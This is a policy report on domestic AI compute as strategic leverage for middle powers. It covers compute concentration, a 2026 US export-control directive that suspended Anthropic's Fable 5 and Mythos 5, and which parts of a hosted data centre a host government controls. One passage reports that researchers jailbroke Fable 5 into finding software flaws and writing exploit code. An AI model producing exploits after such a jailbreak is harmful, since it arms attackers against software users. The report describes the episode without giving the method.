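# Domestic Compute as Strategic Leverage for Middle Powers

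## Why governments want computing power on their own soil

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or *compute*, means the specialised chips that build and run AI models, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Most of it is in the United States. Since 2025, governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have announced large programmes to bring more of it within their borders. The governments promise jobs and growth, but many also describe compute as a strategic asset that a country without leading AI companies could use to protect itself or to bargain with.

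AI companies use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that users get answers faster when companies run inference near them.

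Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep the weights secret. Customers of these *closed* models send their requests to servers the developer controls, on the developer's terms. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough compute can run these *open-weight* models without permission. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and the open or otherwise cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Much of the strategic case for compute depends on the size of this gap, because a country that loses access to the best models can switch to a free one with little loss if the gap is small, but has no good substitute if it is large.

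Middle powers are countries or blocs with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. Nobody has an agreed list. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is a guide for them to "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Chatham House counts sixteen countries and the European Union as middle powers, and they differ a great deal. Singapore and the UK rank third and fourth in the world on the index it uses, while Vietnam ranks 58th. The policy writer Anton Leicht defines middle powers more narrowly, as most advanced economies other than the United States and China.

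### Who holds the world's compute

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total performance. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, puts the world total at 17.1 million and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that around 75 per cent of high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the European Union. Such figures come from a catalogue of chip clusters kept by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2025 showed about three quarters of compute in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the shares are extrapolated from the sites analysts could find.

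Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead, and estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is close to the older figure, but the rest of the world has nearly a fifth of the total by the customs count, compared with roughly a tenth by the older figures. Smuggling also makes the Chinese share less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there.

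Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined contain less computing power than the one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, count only 32 countries that host data centres built for AI.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Many of the chips in middle powers therefore belong to American companies, which limits what the host countries can do with them.

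A country also has to keep building to maintain its share of the world's computing power. The EU promised in 2025 to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), published by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, notes that under some projections of world growth, Europe's share would fall even if the EU kept that promise.

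### Why nobody can store AI for a crisis

Leicht observes in the 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can stockpile oil and gas but not AI output, so the usual comparison between compute and oil does not hold for storage. A chip computes each answer only when a request arrives, and nobody knows the requests beforehand. A country that relies on compute abroad would therefore lose access immediately if the supply stopped.

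Closed AI models also differ from ordinary software. A firm can often keep using a program installed on its own machines after a dispute with the vendor, and serving one more customer costs the vendor almost nothing. A closed AI model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access, and every request uses scarce chips that could have served someone else. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, even though the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months.

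A provider that runs short of computing power has to choose whom to serve. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects that an AI exporter might then put its own training runs or domestic customers first, and could always claim a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht distinguishes this supply squeeze from rising prices and from a complete cut-off, because each needs different protection. The freedom to change vendors is enough against rising prices. A squeeze calls for inference from several countries or costly capacity at home. Nothing fully protects a country from a cut-off, but secure national data centres for security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally would soften the effect.

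A country can store the chips and published open-model weights it needs to run AI, which is the nearest equivalent to a strategic oil reserve. An oil reserve can meet all of a country's demand for a limited time, whereas a stock of chips can meet a limited part of demand for as long as the chips last and the model running on them remains good enough. Companies replace their chips every three to six years. A government that wants such a reserve has to decide in advance which users it will serve.

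Leicht calls any disruption "existential immediately", which seems too strong for most countries today. Losing one company's best model is costly and inconvenient, but not existential, while others remain on sale. The warning becomes more apt as an economy relies more on AI and as the frontier premium grows.

### Three strategic reasons

**Bargaining for frontier access.** Frontier access is the ability of a country's government, armed forces and firms to use frontier models on dependable terms. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed "compute-for-access": a country builds data centres to relieve developers' shortage of inference capacity, and in return asks for guaranteed access to their models, at least on a par with the American commercial market. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* relies more on deterrence than on trade. It argues that foreign companies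 and governments will be more hesitant to restrict access for a continent that already owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Both approaches need leverage. Tech Policy Press, drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, defines leverage as what a government can credibly demand because walking away would hurt the other side too much. A developer with good sites elsewhere can easily walk away, and even a willing developer cannot keep its promise if its own government forbids it. The Future Society, which collected the arguments for a European buildout without endorsing them, lists whether compute can secure access agreements at all as an unresolved question.

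**Sovereign inference** means running models for chosen tasks on capacity that no foreign company or government can switch off. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* lists the candidates: work with data too confidential to send abroad, systems such as power grids or financial markets where even a short interruption is dangerous, and uses that need an answer faster than a distant server can give it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the military argument that a state without domestic compute might lose access in a crisis, when its forces need it most. There is less agreement about how much capacity countries need. Song and colleagues accept that countries need some for health care and national security, but think that advocates of AI sovereignty often overstate the requirement. Leicht adds that even a country that runs all its own inference must keep importing new chips and models, so it gains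 a margin of safety but remains dependent.

**A seat in governance and alignment decisions.** Alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend, involves choosing which values the model follows and what it refuses to do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries providing the infrastructure will have a substantial say over which safety tests developers must run, which values models embed and which uses are allowed, though they concede that the developers' home countries have the first claim. Proponents whose views The Future Society gathered add that a law may stand on firmer legal ground if it applies because a company trains or hosts a model on European soil than if it applies because the company sells there. It is hard to show, however, that hosting adds much to the influence a large market already gives. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that access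 to the European market has by itself changed how large American technology companies behave. Developers also settle much of a model's character during training, which may take place in another country.

These aims require different kinds of data centre. Foreign-owned data centres may be enough for bargaining if they are large and developers badly want them. Sovereign inference is possible with far less capacity, but the government needs control over who runs the data centres and how well they are guarded. Influence over rules depends mostly on which activities fall under the host's jurisdiction. It is therefore hard to judge a government's strategy from the number of chips it announces unless it also says which aim they serve.

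### The economic case is a separate one

Data centres can also bring economic benefits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list construction spending, operating jobs and tax revenue, and suggest that the tax may become essential if automation moves income from wages to company profits. Some governments also hope to export compute. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tested whether this could work using a trade model covering 85 countries. In the model, several developing economies could produce compute cheaply, but few became competitive exporters. Hardware makes up most of the cost and is priced about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, and modest concerns about regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power.

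A site can be profitable without serving any of the host state's strategic aims. For example, a foreign cloud company might build one, fill it with requests from customers in other countries, employ some technicians and pay its taxes. The state gains nothing strategically if it has signed no access agreement, reserved no capacity for its hospitals or army and attached no conditions to the models inside. Conversely, a secure reserve that stands half idle in quiet years will lose money but may still be worth having.

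The two cases overlap in the bargaining argument, because a developer will only trade something for a site it would like to use. Elsewhere, a government that confuses them can end up defending a subsidy on security grounds for a building that adds nothing to security. In 2025 Leicht thought most middle-power projects were heading for a "No Man's Land" of between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents each, with few provisions for security, no serious plans for training and no estimate of how much inference the country needed. Leicht also doubted that they would be profitable, since they would have to compete with much larger operators in the United States and the Gulf.

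### From the plans of 2025 to the disputes of 2026

The plans Leicht was criticising came in quick succession. The EU launched its InvestAI programme in February 2025, with money for very large "gigafactories"; South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June; and the UAE agreed to host the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate project. Security was already one motive, but Chatham House, reviewing national strategies, found it mixed with economic growth, better public services, geopolitical position and the protection of national languages and values. It was hard to tell from the plans which of these aims a given data centre served.

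In early 2025, Leicht advised middle powers to get only enough domestic compute for crucial inference and to seek their leverage in industry, for instance in robotics or chipmaking machinery. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht saw building data centres for foreign developers as the best general way to secure access, because those developers had become short of inference capacity.

Until the summer of 2026, the risk of a country losing access to foreign AI was mostly hypothetical. *The Compute Coalition*, published on 8 June, warned that sanctions, export controls or a change of company policy might restrict a country's access. Four days later, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its two most capable models. Washington later lifted the restriction, but European writers on compute now had a real case to cite, and the Future Society did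 so in the opening paragraph of its August survey.

Analysts disagree about whether Europe should build more data centres. Brookings sees the most realistic opening for middle powers in industrial and physical AI, where they already have factories, robots and operating data. Winter-Levy recommends finding chokepoints in the AI supply chain, which need not be data centres. In Brussels, however, support for more computing capacity grew. In September a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for Europe to hold 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). On 30 November the European Commission presented a plan with the same target (Cuomo, 2026, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*). That would be at least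 three times the EU's current share.

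## How a country can lose access to the best models

A country can lose only part of its access to foreign AI. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht compares three risks to familiar cases. An AI exporter could raise prices like a predatory software vendor, squeeze supply like the oil cartel OPEC, or cut off access completely, much as Russia stopped most of its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022. Domestic compute helps much more with some of these risks than with others.

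### Price rises, throttling and cut-off

Firms mostly reach frontier models through subscriptions or through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the developer's servers and is billed by the *token*, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Either way, the developer can raise the price or keep its strongest version for others. Leicht points out that the developers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and which models they sell. For example, when Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back on sale in July 2026, most subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week and then needed extra credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

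Competition keeps such behaviour in check. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its launch on 9 June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) listed a rival model at $5 and $30. But a lower price elsewhere is little use to a firm that has built its tools and tests around one model and cannot switch cheaply. Leicht therefore wants importing countries to own the software layer that links models to their work, and to avoid data-centre contracts that tie a building to one provider's models, which could leave a country more locked in than before.

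Throttling is harder to see. The exporter keeps selling but delivers less, through lower usage limits, slower answers or waiting lists. It may want to keep prices up, as OPEC does, or need the chips for something else. Some rationing already happens for ordinary commercial reasons. For instance, OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model from July, but only to some customers until it had more capacity. Domestic compute directly remedies throttling if local users have first claim on it.

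In a cut-off, the exporter ends the service entirely. Leicht thinks this would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business abroad for a long time. Leicht also warns importers against spending too much on protection, because a country that ran its whole economy on home-built models and chips, at far above market cost, would run out of money before the emergency it was preparing for.

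### Why access is becoming less certain

In *Cut Off*, a spring 2026 essay, Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce and selective because of security worries, a shortage of chips and the growing role of the US government.

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A careful developer therefore gives it to defenders first, then to vetted customers, and to the public only once a newer model has surpassed it. A ministry or start-up in another country may wait a long time for access. Intelligence agencies may want to delay release further so they can learn which secret flaws the model can find before others repair them.

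Developers also fear theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so developers hesitate to place weights in poorly guarded buildings. Leicht notes that many countries outside the United States have not begun to think about securing their data centres. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, raises the same concern about models that companies use internally before release. A middle power that wants developers to run their best models on its territory therefore needs to offer good security as well as cheap electricity.

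A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of requests. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the research cost. Distillers need nearly unlimited API access, so the natural defence is to restrict it. Leicht cites several reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese "fast followers" owe part of their success to distillation, and argues that no company can recover its research spending if a copy appears within six months. He expects stricter identity checks and more conditions based on customers' location. Some employees of frontier developers think better monitoring would be enough, in which case honest foreign customers would have less reason to fear losing access.

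The chip shortage also weakens importers, because a developer without spare chips can serve a new customer only by giving other customers less. In the spring Anthropic was so short of chips that it was seeking spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Leicht argues that falling prices do not solve this, because last year's abilities get cheaper while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. A large home market gave Europe a good deal of influence over earlier technology companies, but it counts for less when developers are short of chips. Leicht can imagine a rule giving American firms first call on American AI output, modelled on the GAIN Act proposal, which would have given them first refusal on American chips. New data centres can ease the shortage wherever they are built.

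They offer much less protection against restrictions by the US government. Once officials have a formal role in deciding who gets a model, Leicht expects them to use it for other purposes too. The Trump administration already links unrelated demands on allies, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Extra capacity in an allied country might still give American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions, which is part of the argument for hosting data centres in exchange for access.

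### From the Mythos release to the June directive

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rather than release it to the public, Anthropic gave it to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Leicht describes the privileged partners as a limited selection of American corporations. OpenAI then restricted its own cybersecurity model in a similar way. American companies were finding flaws in software used worldwide, while most governments could not run such searches themselves.

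On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project, including operators of power, water and health systems. Anthropic said the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, named fourteen of the countries, among them France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join. Allied countries thus gained access because Anthropic chose to admit particular organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

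On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. The government would have access to qualifying models for up to 30 days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that this preview comes before any other trusted partner may see the model. The order also included a clause stating that it created no licensing requirement.

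A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

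Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the directive. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, though a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the cause to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same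 exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the episode, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

The directive applied to people according to their nationality, wherever they were, so processing a German hospital's requests on chips in Frankfurt would have made no difference. Fable 5 also disappeared from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centres in many countries.

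The directive also does not seem to have been aimed at allies. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over whether to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which opposes the administration, suspects that old hostility was behind the directive, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Either way, the dispute was between Washington and an American company, and leverage that deters Washington from punishing an ally gives little protection when the ally is not the target.

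### What allied governments could do

Foreign governments could do very little about the directive. It bound an American company under American law, and it took effect before a foreign ministry could have convened a meeting. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which gave the British government better technical knowledge than most others had, but in Anthropic's account the institute had no part in the decision to withdraw the model. On 16 June, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), the administration did not intend to let other G7 countries use the models. That conservative outlet was relaying someone else's report, and the restriction ended two weeks later, so the claim supports only limited conclusions.

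Foreign customers still had other models. The directive did not apply to Anthropic's older models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so nobody could withdraw an open-weight model that users had already downloaded. A government running such a model on its own chips would have seen no change to that part of its service.

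Singapore has given one of the clearest official answers. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on the day of the directive, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to look for ways of obtaining frontier models for safety testing. An opposition member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, then asked how the government would secure access if the United States imposed further restrictions. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore should be realistic and make the most of the models it could still get. It said Singapore would spread its risk by working with several providers. The ministry did not claim that Singapore could change American policy or mention data centres.

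### Restoration, and the rules that apply now

Access returned in stages, with US organisations first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

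OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June but, at the US government's request, released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that there were about 20 partners, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said they all appeared to be American companies. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, and the models went on general sale two days later.

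Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but OpenAI describes this as a request. The difference hardly matters to a foreign customer, because a request made two weeks after the Fable directive was hard to refuse.

The rules remain mostly hidden. CNBC reported in July that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that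 outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. Writers at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June.

An allied government can be fairly sure of access to models already on general sale, but much less sure of the next ones. Precedent shows that the Commerce Department can apply export controls to a model overnight. Developers have also moved closer to Washington. On 30 June Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a significant share of computing power for government research. It said it hoped the arrangement could become a template for international coordination, but the commitments apply only to the US government.

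The same department controls exports of the chips a country would need to run models itself. In November it issued a rule restricting sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Few middle powers are likely targets of such rules today. But a government that wants American chips in case the United States restricts its access to models has to buy them before any dispute starts.

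### How much it matters depends on the substitutes

The damage from a cut-off depends on what a country can use instead. Winter-Levy builds four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium.

In *Chokepoint World*, progress is fast and the gap between the best models and the rest is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers find ways to block distillation, and American export controls keep the best chips away from China, so Chinese models fall further behind. Winter-Levy expects that Washington would then have the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. Allies would probably lobby for a special tier of access, especially for their government agencies, while the public in every country got weaker systems. The proposed defence is for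 a country to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or to build some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off.

The other scenarios are *Tiered Access*, *Transform or Die* and *Adopt for Advantage*. Judging by their names, the first seems to combine slow progress with a large gap, the second fast progress with a small gap, and the third slow progress with a small gap. If the gap is large and progress is slow, losing access hurts for a long time because no substitute comes along, but governments have time to negotiate. If the gap is small, losing access is an inconvenience whether progress is fast or slow. The danger then is that a country's own firms and ministries adopt AI slowly, which matters more when AI is changing quickly.

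Domestic compute protects a country best when a cut-off would do the least harm. When open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, a country with enough chips can use them and do without foreign developers almost entirely. When the gap is large, an open model is a poor replacement for what the country has lost, and the protection from domestic chips then depends on whether they can run a closed model that the developer and Washington allow to stay there. The chips are still useful for work that does not need the best model, such as keeping public services going in an emergency.

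Estimates of the present gap are rough. Leicht put the fast followers, such as DeepSeek, six to nine months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. An older estimate quoted by IAPS put Chinese AI as a whole seven to ten months behind, so the delay does not seem to have changed much. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. In late June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its American rival OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with that model on one test of exploiting software flaws. These figures come from informed people with their own interests or from single tests, and none is a systematic measurement of how far open-weight models trail.

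By Leicht's figures, a country that could not use Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had to wait until some time between October 2026 and January 2027 for an open model of similar ability. The same delay leaves a country further behind when frontier models improve quickly, so the two variables in the scenarios are linked. Winter-Levy makes the related point that progress driven by ever larger amounts of compute may both speed up the frontier and widen the leader's advantage.

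### Whether slightly older models are enough

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that AI will make competition so close that small differences between models decide who wins. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to gain microseconds, and Leicht expects similar margins to matter across industries. A government with weaker AI may also be overwhelmed by the applications, complaints and lawsuits that citizens and companies produce with stronger AI. Its armed forces and police would face attackers equipped with stolen, jailbroken or nearly frontier models. Leicht thinks these outcomes are likely enough, though not certain, that a responsible government should not give up access to the best models.

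The trading example is the least convincing of these because trading rewards whoever is first by any margin, and most businesses do not work that way. A hospital does not lose its patients because another hospital's software is six months newer. The worry about overloaded officials is a good reason to have plenty of compute but a weaker reason to insist on frontier access, since sorting a million AI-written letters takes a lot of inference but probably not the best model available.

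The security argument is much stronger. Those 10,000 flaws were found in about two months, and organisations outside Project Glasswing could not have used the same tool to look for them. These organisations were less exposed than this suggests, because many of the partners maintain software that others depend on, and their repairs protect foreign users too. Systems that only one country uses don't get this benefit. If nobody has checked them by the time an open model is equally capable, attackers and defenders will start looking for flaws at the same time.

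Leicht's case also depends on who else loses access. From 12 to 26 June no customer anywhere had Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so no foreign firm fell behind an American competitor because of the directive. By contrast, for 13 days during the GPT-5.6 preview, a small, apparently all-American group had a model that everyone else lacked. That was too short to affect many markets, but a similar arrangement lasting as long as the open-weight lag would seriously handicap foreign firms in software or drug research, even if each still had a usable model.

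MDDI gave Singapore's parliament the opposite view. It said that frontier models help with specific tasks such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these make up a small share of demand, and that capable models are already available for most uses in industry, government and research. This describes the present well, and it contradicts Leicht less than it first appears to, because the ministry's exceptions are the areas where the argument for the best models is strongest. They disagree about how quickly those areas' share of demand will grow. Tiong had also asked how far behind the frontier Singapore could accept being, and the ministry did not give a figure. Without one, a government cannot say which tasks an open model on its own chips could take over, or how many chips it should buy.

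## What a government controls in a data centre it hosts

Even after a government buys or attracts chips, others may be able to stop them from working, because several parties usually share control of a data centre. One company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model that runs on them. Each answers to its home government as well as to the host state, the country where the building stands. What the host would keep after a dispute depends on which of these layers it controls.

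### Land, electricity and buildings

A host government has the most power over land and grid connections. Its authorities grant planning permission and oversee connections to the grid, and a company earns nothing from a site until it has both. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn testimony that Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave in May to an inquiry by France's lower house. Google's witness described a planned 195-hectare site near Châteauroux, in central France. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, co-chairs the project's steering committee, and the grid operators take part. Google had completed its technical studies of the land but did not yet have a building permit.

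A government can ask for a lot before it approves a data centre. *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, proposes tying planning consent and priority for grid connections to the use of renewable power. It also proposes making operators publish the share of their capacity contracted to others. A government could set strategic conditions in the same way, such as requiring that some of the chips serve its hospitals in an emergency. Once the site is running, the government can still inspect it, tax it or, at the extreme, cut its power, but it can no longer withhold permission.

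The company that sells the computing often doesn't own the building. Amazon told the French inquiry that its fifteen data centres in France are all in *colocation*, meaning that it rents space in another firm's facility. Google's Paris cloud region consists of three such sites, and Microsoft also leases. In Britain, CITP counted 348 data centres at the end of 2025, with about 2 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Of these, 65 per cent were colocation sites and only 16 were hyperscale. The market has 117 operators, but a small number of global companies own or control almost all of it. Even a domestic landlord gives a government only limited control, because it can lock the doors and switch off the cooling but cannot log in to the tenant's servers.

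### Chips, staff and software

The chips usually belong to the cloud company or to a specialist firm that rents them out. They are the expensive part of a data centre, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost. The host state can tax the chips, forbid their removal or, if it has emergency powers, requisition them. But the owner can lock or erase the machines over the network, and nearly every middle power has to import replacements.

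Local technicians guard the data centre and replace failed parts, and the host government can require them to be residents or hold a security clearance. The engineers who control the machines can work from anywhere. They use software called the control plane, which starts and stops machines, assigns them to customers and checks who may log in. The cloud company writes this software and often runs it for many countries at once. If the company refuses a ministry's login, the ministry cannot use the machines, even if they are nearby.

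Encryption keys determine who can read the data. Amazon said that it encrypts all customer data by default with keys that it manages, but customers can choose to keep the keys in their own hardware. Microsoft offers a similar choice and warned that customers who lose their own key lose their data. Neither company could tell the Assemblée nationale what proportion of customers hold their own keys. A ministry that holds its own keys prevents the cloud company, and any court that gives the company orders, from reading its stored files. Holding the keys does not keep the service running, so the ministry could still lose access to the machines that process those files.

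### Model weights and updates

The weights of a closed model belong to its developer. To serve customers from a data centre abroad, the developer or its cloud partner places a copy there, normally encrypted. A host state could order the company to hand over that copy. If the company's own government forbade this, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and would have a strong reason to delete the copy first. This conflict does not arise with open-weight models, whose weights are public.

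Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model on a local site falls behind without continuing access to its provider. The software around it also needs security updates. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, said that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, estimates that attackers take five days on average to identify and exploit an unrepaired flaw, and that other professionals had told her 24 hours. Microsoft's technology director replied that systems do not stop overnight without updates and that the danger would take several half-years to become serious, because an attack needs many small steps and defenders can block any one of them. Microsoft has an interest in making disconnected systems look safe, and models such as Mythos, which find flaws automatically, make the shorter estimates more plausible than they were a few years ago.

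### American law in a foreign building

American operators have to obey American law wherever their servers are. Three kinds of rule matter most here, and they have quite different effects.

The CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data are stored in another country. Microsoft says that a demand for the content of files requires a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a serious, specific crime. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that on 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

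In May 2026, Chatelain also asked the companies what they would do once they had lost every appeal. Google answered that it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Microsoft and Amazon described the legal challenges they would bring and the technical barriers that might leave them nothing readable to hand over. Chatelain took the lack of a direct answer to mean that they would comply. Few disclosures are on record. Microsoft said that it had never passed on data from a European public administration and knew of one case involving a private company in three years. Amazon said that it had never given the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. The CLOUD Act threatens the secrecy of what a ministry types into a model, but it does not give the American government the power to stop the model from answering.

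US sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people or organisations they name, and the penalties can include prison.

The chips in a data centre are subject to US export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it, but Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, that other countries had already learned that Washington was willing and able to control their access. Deals between governments followed, including one in May 2025 in which the United Arab Emirates agreed to a five-gigawatt campus and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with the security terms still to be worked out.

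American export rules also continue to apply after delivery. Sending a chip on to another country or giving it to a different user in the same country can require a new licence. A firm that repairs chips while knowing of a violation risks penalties. The owner of a domestic data centre full of Nvidia chips therefore depends on Washington for expansion, replacement and repair, though the chips already installed would keep running during a dispute.

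### The prosecutor's email account

The most discussed test of American reach into Europe concerned the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan after the court's judges had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The order threatened anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support". In May the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

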